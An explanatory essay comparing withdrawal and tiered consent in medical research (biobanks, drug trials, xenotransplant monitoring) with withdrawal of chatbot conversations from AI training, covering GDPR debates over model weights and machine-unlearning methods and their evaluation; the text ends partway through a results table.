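Because each level of withdrawal includes the ones before it, a participant who enjoys filling in questionnaires but doesn't want anyone following her medical records has to give up both. The names of the levels can also mislead. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* uses "partial withdrawal" for an exit that ends the collection of new health records. Genomics England's *Withdrawal from the National Genomic Research Library* uses the same term for an exit that ends contact but lets the collection of new health information continue. Someone who belonged to both British programmes could choose partial withdrawal in each and stop the collection of health information in only one. The Million Women Study avoids this problem because the descriptions of its first two choices, in the University of Oxford's *How can I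 withdraw from the study?*, state what happens to medical records.

Clinical trials divide participation by activity. In 2010 guidance, the US health department (HHS) describes a trial of an experimental chemotherapy for lung cancer. Patients receive up to six monthly cycles of the drug, then have a chest scan, an interview and a physical examination after the last cycle and every six months for five years. One patient wants to leave after two cycles because the side effects are unacceptable. HHS recommends that the researcher ask whether the patient is leaving the whole trial or only the drug treatment, and explain why follow-up matters for safety. If the patient agrees to follow-up, it continues after the drug treatment stops.

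Researchers have a practical reason to ask patients who leave a trial whether they can keep collecting information about them. Patients who stop a drug because it made them ill can tell researchers a good deal about its dangers, and a trial that loses them may make the drug look safer than it is. But researchers want these patients to say yes, and a patient who found it hard to leave may feel pressured to stay. It therefore matters that HHS requires researchers to stop collecting new information, including from medical records and password-protected internet forums, if the patient wants to withdraw from everything.

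NUKLEUS, a German platform that manages Covid-19 studies, found that tiers are easier to offer when participants consent than when they withdraw. *Managing withdrawals and exclusions of study participants in COVID-19-research by NUKLEUS* (Valentin, Rau and colleagues, 2025) describes consent forms with optional boxes. Depending on the study, participants could say yes or no to researchers contacting them again, contacting their family doctor, obtaining their health insurance data, sending coded data outside the EU, or passing data and samples to companies.

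In principle, participants could have taken back each of these answers separately, but the designers rejected this because of the "immense administrative effort". Every withdrawal has to reach a trusted third party in Greifswald that manages the consent forms, an institute in Göttingen that keeps the clinical data, a Berlin hospital that keeps the scans, and a separate system that tracks the samples. In two of the three studies, participants can stop giving samples, refuse all further contact (which also ends sampling), have their identifying details deleted, or leave completely. The remaining study offers only the last two options. Someone who changes their mind only about sending data abroad must leave completely, and the researchers then delete all their data and destroy their samples.

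By the end of September 2024, 234 of 6,996 adult participants had withdrawn, 182 of them partially and 52 completely. Valentin and colleagues count the partial withdrawals as a success because the platform kept data it would otherwise have lost. They state this aim openly, and it shaped the menu. They wanted several ways to withdraw that involve no deletion, and staff explain the choices to people who want to leave. A chatbot company that designed a menu with the same aim would probably also get many partial withdrawals, whether or not the choices matched what users wanted.

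### Whether people understand and use the choices

Tiered consent helps only people who know what they agreed to. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* reports a survey of biobank participants at a Canadian teaching hospital about what they remembered of the consent discussion. While 78% felt it had given them enough understanding, their memories of it were incomplete.

| Topic | Participants who recalled discussing it |
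|---|---|
| Donating biological material | 87% |
| Possible genetic research | 66% |
| Use of health information about their disease | 64% |
| Use of samples by other hospitals or universities | 48% |
| Use of information about them in population databases | 44% |
| Use of samples by for-profit drug companies | 20% |

People remembered giving the sample far better than they remembered who might receive it. Some participants may have known who might receive it at the time and later forgotten. Even so, someone who has forgotten that drug companies may use a sample has no reason to look for a way to withdraw consent for that use.

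There is less evidence on whether finer consent choices help than there is debate about them. D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann (2015), in *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, found few publications that connected the ethical arguments for different consent models with studies of what participants think. In Austria, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) compared two levels of detail in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*. After consulting five experts, they had seven heart patients, aged 55 to 74, each try two versions of a smartphone consent form, in varying order. One version put all recipients and purposes on a single screen. The other had patients match particular data to particular recipients over several screens.

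The two versions did not differ significantly in ease of use, effort, the patients' sense of control or their willingness to share. Willingness averaged 5 out of 7 for both. The sense of control was higher for the simple version, at 5.62 against 4.86, but with seven people that gap could easily be chance. In the interviews, most patients still said they preferred the detailed version, and some liked having time to reflect. They wanted both control and little work, which Pakianathan and colleagues call the control-burden paradox.

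The patients' comments about recipients are more useful for design than the scores. They were content with shortcuts for doctors and researchers, whom they trusted, but wanted detailed control over sharing with insurers and public authorities. Several felt that AI was everywhere and opaque, and wanted forms to disclose its use at the start. The patients were volunteers who had tracked their own health for more than a year, and they used a prototype rather than a real service. Dynamic consent is meant to let people change their answers over time, but the study could not show whether they would come back months later to do so.

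In real programmes, where the evidence is rougher but covers more people, people do use partial withdrawal options when there are only a few. At NUKLEUS, 171 of the 234 people who withdrew only refused further contact, which also seems to be the most common choice at UK Biobank. Most people who withdrew wanted to be left alone, and few seem to have wanted finer control over who used their data. The most common reason for partial withdrawal in medicine hardly applies to chatbots, because they rarely contact people first. Marit, for example, starts every conversation herself.

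The burden of taking part also affects how many people withdraw. In the NUKLEUS study of severely ill hospital patients, who had frequent examinations, about 14% withdrew or had to be excluded. In the study that recruited people months after their infection, the figure was 0.06%. Training on chats imposes no burden users can feel, so a chatbot company could see very few withdrawals even if many users would object on reflection.

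### The parts of a chatbot

A chat service does at least six things with a conversation besides replying to the user. Each could have its own withdrawal option, and most have some counterpart in research.

| Component | What would stop if Marit left it | Nearest choice in medical research |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company uses her new chats to build models | No further use in new studies |
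| Human review | Staff or contractors read her chats | None, because researchers have to examine the data |
| Retention | The company stores her chats after a conversation ends | Destruction of samples and data |
| Memory | The assistant carries details from one chat into the next | No further access to health records |
| Personalisation | The company tailors content or advertising to her | No further contact, though the match is loose |
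| Sharing | Other organisations receive her chats | The NUKLEUS boxes on companies and foreign transfers |

ChatGPT already separates several of these. Marit can switch off training and keep her chat history, and she can delete a saved memory without deleting the chat it came from. Claude's consumer users can also opt out of training and keep using the assistant. The chatbots offer more partial withdrawal than NUKLEUS, which let people refuse further contact or sampling but made them leave completely to take back any other answer. Partial withdrawal is easier for OpenAI, which can apply an account setting in software, than for a German hospital, which has to find a physical blood sample.

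With separate switches, people may think that one covers more than it does. Deleting a chat, for instance, may leave behind a memory taken from it. UK Biobank's ladder avoids this problem because each step includes the ones before it. A chat service could offer both a short ladder and, for anyone who wants more control, the six separate switches. The first step might end training, sharing and personalised advertising. The second would also end memory and any storage not required for security, and the last would close the account and delete what the company still holds.

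Human review needs the clearest explanation, because people don't expect it. Pistilli and Trevelin recall that users of voice assistants agreed to recordings to improve the service, then discovered years later that contractors were listening, sometimes to intimate conversations the device had recorded by accident. Their agreement mentioned improvement but gave them no separate choice about whether people could listen. Some review probably has to remain compulsory, since people who planned to misuse an assistant would be the first to opt out of safety checks. A company can still separate safety review from the reading it does to improve its products, and let users refuse the latter.

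The chemotherapy example applies most directly at the clinic. When Marit regrets agreeing to the AI note-taker, her doctor could ask what she wants to stop. She may not want the tool used at future visits, or she may accept it but want the supplier to delete the audio once the notes are finished. She may mind only that the supplier could train its software on her voice. Without asking, the doctor could give up a tool that Marit might have accepted on narrower terms, or dismiss her regret as a passing worry.

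Consent is harder to divide for a loan application. The bank needs Marit's financial history to decide, so she can't withdraw it and still expect an answer. But training the next scoring system on that history is a separate use, which she could refuse. Tiers of data use don't settle whether she can refuse the score itself, because that question concerns the decision rather than the data.

### How many choices are enough

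Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that better consent can achieve this much. People already face requests from thousands of services, and those who get too many stop reading and agree to everything. If each service offered six switches, Marit would have more decisions to make and no more time to make them. Her fatigue is a good argument against long menus, but a weaker one against a few choices with protective defaults, which Pistilli and Trevelin themselves favour, because those defaults protect people who do nothing. Much of the debate about training concerns how strongly people stick with default settings.

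Pistilli and Trevelin also discuss the philosopher Catherine Flick's suggestion that consent is a waiver of normal expectations. On this view, Marit should not have to specify everything a company may do. She can expect it to use her chats to answer her and for little else, and it needs her agreement only to go further. Tiers then cover the few further uses that companies commonly want, such as training, sharing and advertising. This approach fits the heart patients, who wanted to focus their effort on the recipients they distrusted.

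Pistilli and Trevelin raise a harder objection, which they call the scope problem. People can agree to the collection of their data, but they cannot foresee what a generative system will produce from it. Their example is a voice actor who records audiobooks for a speech system, which could later imitate the actor's voice in political endorsements or hate speech. A tier limited to audiobooks would help if the company controlled every use of the model and enforced the limit. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated agreements with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used, but Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how much these agreements will protect actors.

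Tiers by purpose work in a biobank because each study is a separate project, so the biobank can release a sample for cancer research and withhold it from a drug company. A general-purpose model can't be divided this way. The same training run serves the translator, the bank and the advertiser, so Marit can't contribute to the translation alone. For chat training, she can only say yes or no to training as a whole. Her answer also applies to uses that nobody has thought of yet, so a yes accepts all of them. Purpose tiers could still work for narrower systems, such as a credit score or a medical note-taker, where the developer knows what the model is for.

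The temporality problem concerns what happens after someone has consented. Training leaves traces in a model that a later refusal does not remove. Developers adapt the model into new versions, and its output can become training material for other models, so the original agreement has less and less to do with the current use. Pistilli and Trevelin call this "consent decay". Tiers and reminders can't reverse it, but they can limit how much new data enters under an old agreement. A company could remind users of their settings once a year and ask again when it introduces a use they wouldn't expect. The experts whom Pakianathan and colleagues consulted wanted people to be able to see and set expiry dates for their data. The patients were mostly indifferent to how long organisations stored it, so data should probably expire by default, without people having to ask.

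UK Biobank offers some evidence that reminding people they can leave need not drive them away. Participants in the focus groups said that nearly every message told them they did not have to take part, and they described this as a reason for trusting the project. They welcomed these reminders but resisted demands for a new decision.

Tiered consent doesn't help if people must accept every tier to use the service. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ruled against Facebook for requiring account holders to accept the collection of data from its other services and from outside websites. According to Pistilli and Trevelin, the authority saw this as an abuse of market power because users would not have accepted such tracking if Facebook had not dominated the market. Partial withdrawal therefore carries over to chat services only if refusing one tier leaves the rest of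 the service intact, a requirement that in medicine comes from the no-penalty standard. It also needs common names for the tiers, so that "partial" means the same thing at every company.

Tiered consent cannot resolve Pistilli and Trevelin's remaining objection, which they call the autonomy trap: borrowers' own data help to train the scores that later count against them. Marit could refuse to let the bank train on her history and still be scored by a system that learned from other people's.

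Delegation is the obvious remedy for people who would rather not choose at all, and the UK Biobank participants show that some people want it. Marit would need a delegate who answers to users. A consumer organisation or a data protection authority could publish recommended settings that people could adopt with one click, if companies had to accept such instructions. Pakianathan and colleagues suggest that people could set their preferences by talking to a generative AI system, with defaults based on how much they trust each recipient. That would spare Marit from working through menus, but if the system came from the company that wanted her data, its maker would have a stake in her decision.

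## What withdrawal cannot undo

By the time Marit changes her mind, someone has usually already used her data. Medical research faced this problem long before AI companies did. Volunteers who leave a study usually don't take their data with them. Researchers have to stop collecting new data from them, but may keep much of what they already hold, and in some trials are required to keep it.

### Data that stays in the study

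HHS lets researchers it funds keep and analyse whatever they collected before a volunteer left, even if the data identify that person, provided the analysis falls within the plan an ethics committee approved. The researchers don't need the volunteer's agreement, according to NIH's *Subject Withdrawal from Research*. They may still choose to delete the data, as in HHS's example of a researcher who studies a community's social networks and leaves out one person who asks. American health privacy law is a little stricter. If patients revoke their permission in writing, researchers may keep using the health information they hold only as far as needed to protect the study's integrity.

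Researchers who test new drugs and medical devices have no such choice. The FDA (2008), the US agency that regulates these products, requires them to keep all data gathered before a volunteer left. The consent form cannot offer to remove that data, according to the University of Utah IRB's *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials* (an IRB is an American ethics committee).

Drug trials keep the data collected before a patient withdraws because deleting it would make the results less valid. Validity already suffers when patients drop out because the drug made them ill. Statisticians call this informative censoring, meaning that people go missing for reasons connected with what the study measures. The FDA also worries that without the earlier data, a company could miss harms and fail to protect the remaining volunteers, and that an unscrupulous company could improve its results by encouraging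 patients who did badly to withdraw.

The FDA applies the rule even to people who never agreed to take part. American regulations allow some emergency research on patients who are too ill to consent. In 1996 the FDA rejected a proposal to let a patient's legal representative keep the data out of its review, on the grounds that "The fact of having been in an investigation cannot be taken back." The limit therefore rests on what other patients would lose, not on a promise by the participant. A company that wants the same limit for a chatbot needs a reason of similar weight.

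### Where biobanks put the cut-off

A cut-off point is the moment after which withdrawing no longer affects a given use of the data. In an FDA-regulated trial, that moment is when the data is collected. Biobanks set it later, when researchers start or finish using the data, so people who withdraw can stop only future uses.

The wording that Melham and colleagues collected varies widely in its details. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes a leaver's data and destroys the samples, but projects already under way keep their de-identified copies. CARTaGENE in Canada closes the data to researchers but does not withdraw it from current or completed studies. A template for biobanks around the world mentions only analyses "already done" as unaffected by withdrawal. If someone leaves a month into a five-year project, their data would therefore stay in it for almost five more years under HUNT's rule,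 but might not under the template's.

Biobanks have practical reasons for these limits. Once they have shared data with outside researchers, they can hardly trace every copy, and nobody can pick one person's contribution out of a published summary. HUNT adds that its partners need to know they can finish the work they start. Leaving also creates a new record. LifeGene in Sweden keeps a few personal details about people who leave so that its staff do not contact them again, and a chat service would likewise have to record who had refused to let it train on their data.

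International guidance used to give research participants more control over their samples and data after they withdrew. UNESCO's 2003 declaration on genetic data called for researchers to handle these as the participant wished. By 2009, guidelines for epidemiological studies let researchers refuse such requests if they had made this clear at the outset. Melham and colleagues suspect that research ethics has passed "the high watermark of withdrawal".

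### Stem cells and pig organs

Withdrawal is harder still when the donated material multiplies. Scientists can turn a donated sample into a line of pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. They can grow such a line indefinitely, send it around the world and make many derivatives from it, as *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) points out. If the donor withdraws, the original laboratory can destroy its own stock, but other laboratories will have theirs.

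*Identification and Re-consent of Existing Cord Blood Donors* describes an Australian project that sought mothers' consent to make stem cell lines from their babies' cord blood, which they had already donated to public banks. The consent form left it to the mother to tell her child, once the child reached adulthood, that scientists might be using the cells. By the time the child was old enough to decide whether to withdraw, the withdrawal period would be long over and any tracing would be extremely difficult.

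Ethicists disagree about whether donors of such material should have a right to withdraw. Hug, Hermerén and Johansson (2012), in *Withdrawal from Biobank Research*, identified five areas that need more attention before anyone can settle the question. *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* defends the right but would let participants waive it in certain cases. Scientists who tell a donor that they cannot recall the cells are in effect asking for such a waiver.

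Surgeons have begun to transplant organs from genetically modified pigs, and a pig virus might spread from a recipient to other people. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, an international consensus statement, supports lifetime monitoring of recipients and their close contacts. Some authors would also make recipients give up the right to stop being monitored. They call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release.

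In *Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials*, Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon (2025) reject contracts that bind recipients to monitoring. Their four-year study included interviews with transplant candidates, transplant experts and research ethicists. They want trials to tell patients before they enrol how long the monitoring will last. But they think a recipient who later refuses it should be free to leave, and that health authorities can use their ordinary powers if that person develops suspicious symptoms.

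Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, thinks the dispute is unnecessary because recipients need anti-rejection drugs for life and will stay in touch with their doctors anyway. Anyone who stopped taking the drugs would lose the organ and die. That is convincing for a heart, but a patient whose pig kidney fails may be able to go back to dialysis. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* also warns that removing a transplant does not necessarily end the need for monitoring. Some people could therefore live for years with a reason to leave monitoring while others have reason to want them to stay.

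The same article recommends that trials distinguish between withdrawing from research and any medical and public health duties that continue afterward. Chat services could make a similar distinction. After Marit withdraws her chats from training, a company may still have good reason to keep some of them for a time to investigate abuse, as long as it uses them for nothing else.

### Forms that promise too much

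Limits like these do less harm when people know about them. Kaaya (2025), in the University of Tartu doctoral thesis *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science*, examined statements about withdrawal in consent documents from a Finnish and a German biobank. Kaaya compared them with the applicable laws and policies, then worked out what a reader without legal training would take them to mean. This last step draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners infer more than a speaker's literal words because they expect the speaker to be truthful, relevant and informative enough.

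Both sets of documents promised more than law or practice delivers. The German documents implied that the biobank would delete or anonymise all the personal data of anyone who withdrew. The Finnish documents confused withdrawing consent with the GDPR's right to object, and promised to remove all health-related data.

This is partly because consent to a procedure can be separate from the legal basis for processing the data it produces. A biobank may ask for consent to take blood but rely on the public interest as its legal basis for processing the data, in which case withdrawing consent does not by itself stop the processing. Even if the biobank relied on consent to process the data, another legal basis may let it continue, and German law permits some research on health data without consent.

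Kaaya studied only two biobanks and inferred from their documents what readers would understand, without asking donors. The lesson is still sound and easy to follow. Researchers should state the limit on withdrawal before people agree, as HHS also recommends. Kaaya adds the moral reason that consent obtained with misleading promises can be legally valid and still fail to justify what researchers do. The same lesson applies to AI. A chat service that offers Marit a training switch without mentioning that her earlier chats stay in use encourages the same false belief.

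### Is a trained model a finished analysis?

AI developers could use the research rules to argue that they owe Marit nothing once training is over:

1. Withdrawal need not reach analyses that researchers have already finished.
2. Training a model is a finished analysis.
3. Therefore, withdrawal need not reach a model that a company has already trained.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

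The main reason for the rule about finished analyses is validity, which is mostly not a concern for chat assistants. A general-purpose model does not estimate a quantity that Marit's departure would distort, and OpenAI already trains its models without the chats of users who opt out.

Validity does matter for her bank. If borrowers who had defaulted could pull their records out of the data behind a credit score, the score would understate the risk of lending to people like them, just as a drug trial would miss side effects if the patients who had them could withdraw their data. A program that looks for tumours on scans would likewise seem more accurate than it is if patients whose tumours it had missed could remove their scans. The FDA's reasoning applies fairly well to narrow systems like these, at least for the records that developers use to test accuracy.

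The other premise, that training is a finished analysis, is true in one respect, since the weights stop changing when training ends. The company's daily use of the model afterward does not distinguish training from a clinical trial, because doctors also keep using trial results, sometimes for decades.

A more important difference is what remains in use. A trial produces figures such as the share of patients who recovered, which don't contain any participant's words. BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection commissioner, warns that a language model can reproduce personal information from its training text word for word. Developers also build new models from old ones, as the Apertus project does, so a person may still influence a model whose training began after she withdrew. That looks much more like a new use than a finished one, and biobanks stop new uses when a participant withdraws.

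A stem cell line is therefore a better comparison than a published result. Developers can copy a model, send it abroad and adapt it into new models, and if they publish the weights, they can't recall copies others have downloaded. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, treat both trained models and derived cell lines as new stages in the life of the data. They want reviewers to ask at such stages whether the original permission still covers the present use, without repeating the full review every time. For a chatbot, a natural time to ask would be when developers start a new model from old weights.

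The comparison is limited because a cell line carries its donor's genome, while a model carries at most a trace of Marit. Developers can reasonably reply that one person's influence is too small to matter. For ordinary chats, this is a strong argument against altering a finished model, since she would gain almost nothing. It is weaker for a passage that the model has memorised. And if leaving out her data makes no difference to the company, it has little excuse for using that data in its next model. Someone who objects to taking part on moral grounds may also not care how small her part was.

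Developers also object to the cost. Retraining a large model each time a user withdrew would be extremely expensive, and unlearning methods, which try to remove data without full retraining, are a separate subject. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes European regulators' ChatGPT task force as concluding that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" with the GDPR, but that leaves open what compliance requires. High costs are a good reason for a company to collect withdrawals and wait to act on them until the next training run, when it has to prepare the data anyway, but not to ignore them at that point.

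### Do the weights contain personal data?

In the EU, Marit's claim on a trained model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, thinks they do not. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) therefore concludes that storing a language model is not "processing" under the GDPR, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. On this view, Marit could ask the provider to disclose, correct or delete what the system takes in and produces about her, but she would have no such claim on the model itself.

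The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes the middle position that a model contains the few personal details it memorised because they appeared often in the training data. A prompt can retrieve these details, but whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. This position would protect a celebrity's birthday, which thousands of pages repeat, more readily than Marit's account of her divorce.

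The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which oversees the consistent application of the GDPR, leaves national authorities to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), such a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that somebody could extract training data about individuals from it or that users could obtain such data through their queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and developers have to document their claims of anonymity. This test fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's flat denial, because models memorise some text and the amount varies.

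Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, but the article does not cover what the company does with the model afterwards. If the weights contain Marit's personal data, storing and running the model continues to use that data, so the company needs another legal basis after she withdraws her consent, such as legitimate interest. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it.

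According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation. If personal data remain in the model, the authorities decide case by case how far the original breach affects its later use. Before another organisation, such as Marit's bank, deploys a model that still contains personal data, it should check that the developer did not break the law in training it. That check would not reveal Marit's withdrawal, because it concerns whether the training was lawful.

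### From January to September

Suppose a chat service asks for consent before training on conversations. Marit agrees in January, the company trains a model in March, she withdraws in June, and the company trains its next model in September. The effect of her withdrawal depends on which of four rules the company follows. Each rule includes the ones above it.

| Rule | Her chats from January to June | The September model | The March model |
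|---|---|---|---|
| Future collection only | The company keeps them. | The company may train it on them. | No change |
| Stored data deleted | The company deletes them from her account, but copies may remain in training sets. | The company may train it on the remaining copies. | No change |
| Exclusion from the next model | The company also removes them from its training sets. | The company trains it without them, though traces remain if it starts from the March weights. | No change |
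| Removal from the current model | The company keeps no copies for training. | The company trains it without them or their traces. | The company alters or replaces it. |

If the company stops only future collection, Marit gets roughly what HHS guarantees a research volunteer and what OpenAI's opt-out offers now. She withdrew her chats in June, so she will probably be surprised when the company starts a new project with them in September. Deleting the chats from her account helps if someone breaks into it, but it may not keep them out of the new model.

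Exclusion from the next model is the closest match to a full exit from a biobank, and it should be the minimum for chat services. It takes little work if the company can still link training data to accounts, and it gives Marit more than the table shows. Her chats from April to June came too late for the March model and never enter the September one, so her withdrawal is complete for those chats, and only the ones from January to March leave a trace.

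The company still needs a cut-off, because it has to fix the training set before training begins. If it does so on 15 August, a withdrawal on 20 August will only take effect with the following model. That is a fair limit if the company publishes the date and doesn't set it earlier than the work requires. The company should also say whether the new model starts from old weights, because a user who reads that her chats were excluded won't expect that the model could inherit traces of them.

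Removal from the March model is harder to justify as a routine right because Marit would gain little and it could cost a lot. The EDPB's test suggests where to make an exception. If someone could realistically get the model to reveal what she wrote about her divorce, she has a strong claim that the company should fix or retire it. Otherwise, she can wait until the company replaces the model.

The withdrawal cut-offs used in research can also apply to AI, but their timing has to change to fit the reasons for having them. A company could explain its cut-off in two sentences next to the consent button: "If you change your mind, we will leave your chats out of every model whose training set we have not yet finalized. We will not change models that we have already trained, unless they can reveal what you wrote."

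## Removing a person's data from a trained model

A company that promises to fix any model that can reveal what a user wrote needs a way to do it. Suppose Marit withdraws in June, and somebody then finds that the March model will complete her sentence about the divorce from its opening words. The company could retrain the model without her chats, alter the existing weights, or put a filter between the model and its users. It could also have limited her influence on the model before training began. Changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used is called machine unlearning. Researchers have a clear standard for it, but the methods that meet it take a lot of computation, and most of those that take less fall short.

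### The model that would have existed

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) judges a removal by comparison with training that never used the data. If a company trains a model on Marit's chats and then removes them, each possible model should be exactly as likely to result as if the company had never used the chats. The comparison is between probabilities rather than individual weights because training starts with random numbers and takes the data in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two different models.

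Developers of large models can rarely meet that standard, so a looser version allows a stated gap. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out a common form of it. Let U be the model after removal, R a model retrained without the data, and S any set of possible models, such as all those that would finish Marit's sentence correctly. For every such set:

Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ

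Here ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any outcome can be under one model than under the other, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, nobody can tell the two models apart. If ε is 0.1, an outcome can be at most about 1.1 times as likely under one model as under the other, before adding δ. So if a retrained model would finish Marit's sentence by luck once in 1,000 training runs, the altered model could do so up to about 1.1 times in 1,000, plus δ.

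A model can meet the standard and still give out facts about Marit. If she also mentioned her divorce on a public forum, a retrained model might still have picked it up there. A model that refuses every question about her may fail the test, since a retrained model would have no special reason to refuse. Yoon and colleagues therefore want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and to call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. This makes sense for withdrawal, because a user who reads that a company has "unlearned" her data will assume that her contribution is gone.

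A model can also keep a skill it learned from data that has since been removed. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The model might stop reproducing those solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them. One person's chats are unlikely to teach a model a skill, but the combined chats of thousands of people who withdraw together might have done so.

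### Retraining, whole or in shards

The surest method is to delete the person's data, discard the model's weights and train again from random ones. Continuing to train the old weights does not count as full retraining. Full retraining for every request would be far too expensive, so Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training).

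The company divides its data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. The models never exchange anything, so Marit's data can affect only the model for her shard. To answer a question, the company puts it to all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. When Marit leaves, the company retrains only her shard's model, without her data. It can save more time by adding each shard's data in slices during training and storing a copy of the weights before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy made before her data went in. For a single request, slicing makes retraining at most about 1.5 times as fast on average.

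The savings depend on how many people leave at once. With S shards of equal size, a random request misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/S. All of K requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The average number of shards that need retraining is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). With 20 shards, this gives:

| Requests | Shards to retrain if the company handles them together | Shard retrainings if it handles each one separately |
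|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 60 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 100 |

With 20 shards, a company that retrained the affected shard after each of 100 requests would do the work of five full retrainings. If it waited and handled the requests together, it would do the work of one, but sharding would have saved it almost nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard, or 60 in this example.

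They expected requests to be rare, and cited evidence of about one per million data items. Withdrawing from chat training could be much more common, since it may take only a click. About 0.4% of UK Biobank's participants have withdrawn fully. If the same share of a chat service's 10 million users withdrew, that would be 40,000 people, and their requests would affect each of 20 shards many times over.

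One person's data could also be spread across many shards. If Marit had ten conversations and the company scattered them at random, then by the same formula her withdrawal alone would affect about eight of the 20 shards. A company that uses shards should therefore keep each person's data in the same shard.

More shards would reduce the retraining needed, but each model would learn from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. They handled eight removal requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. They recovered most of the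 lost accuracy in such cases by starting from a model already trained on public data, but this helps only people whose data was added later.

This suits Marit's bank better than her chatbot. A credit score comes from a fairly simple model of customer records, like the shopping example, and the bank could retrain it whole or in shards without much trouble. The main objection is still that withdrawals could make the score less valid. A chatbot built on 20 shards would have to run 20 weaker models to write each answer.

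A newer design, *FlexOlmo* (2025), also separates data, but by organisation. Each data owner further trains a public 7-billion-parameter model on its private data, and the results become modules of one larger model. The full version combines eight data sets and has 37 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison, the modular model averaged 47.8 across eight benchmarks, against 51.5 for a model trained on all the data at once, using twice the computing. Developers can drop a hospital's module if the hospital leaves, but they can't build one for every patient, so Marit would depend on her clinic's decision.

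### Changing the weights directly

Most research on removing data from language models is about methods that take much less computation than retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews dozens of these methods, and three of them show the main ideas.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The program measures how badly the model predicts each next word of Marit's text, then adjusts the weights to make the predictions worse. After enough rounds, the model no longer produces her sentences. But the model uses the same weights for all other text, and the procedure has no natural stopping point, so it can ruin the model's writing in general. Developers therefore usually also train the model to keep predicting a sample of other text well.

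Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the probability that the model now gives to Marit's text with the probability that the original model gave it. As the text becomes less likely, NPO makes smaller adjustments, which limits the damage to the model.

Representation misdirection (RMU) alters a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces when the model reads text. It changes the weights so that the unwanted text produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while other text produces the same activations as before. Researchers have used it mainly to make models worse at answering questions on hazardous biology and hacking.

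None of these methods is designed to directly recreate the model that would have existed without the data. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because they make certain outputs less likely, and RMU as obfuscation, because it scrambles the model's response to certain subjects. All three need the text they are supposed to remove, so the company has to keep Marit's chats until the procedure is finished.

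### How researchers test removal

A proper test needs a model retrained without the person's data for comparison, so researchers work with small models or invented data. The benchmark TOFU uses profiles of fictional authors, which no model can have learned about elsewhere. Researchers train one model on all the profiles and another on all but a few. They then try to remove those few from the first model and check whether it behaves like the second. Their main measure is the probability each model assigns to the correct answer to a question, relative to several wrong ones.

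Other tests check for hidden traces of the data. A membership inference attack is a way to guess from a model's responses whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers also rephrase questions, translate them, compress the model or train it a little further to see whether the missing information comes back.

Many studies don't compare their results with a model retrained without the person's data. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use the TOFU benchmark without this comparison and count a removal as successful if the model no longer gives the right answer. A model that refuses to answer does very well by that measure. The ranking of methods also depends on the scoring. Xu, Du and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method strongly suppressed the target information but moved the model away from the retrained one it should have matched, which lowered its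 privacy score. When the scoring left out privacy, that method ranked above methods that had beaten it.

### Information that comes back

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how long removal lasts. They made 100 successive requests to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, then briefly trained it on the removed material. Before any removal, the model scored 78.9% on the material to be removed and 65.5% on the material to be kept.

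| Method | Forgotten material, after removal | Forgotten material, after brief training | Kept material, after removal | Kept material, after brief training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, moderate | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |

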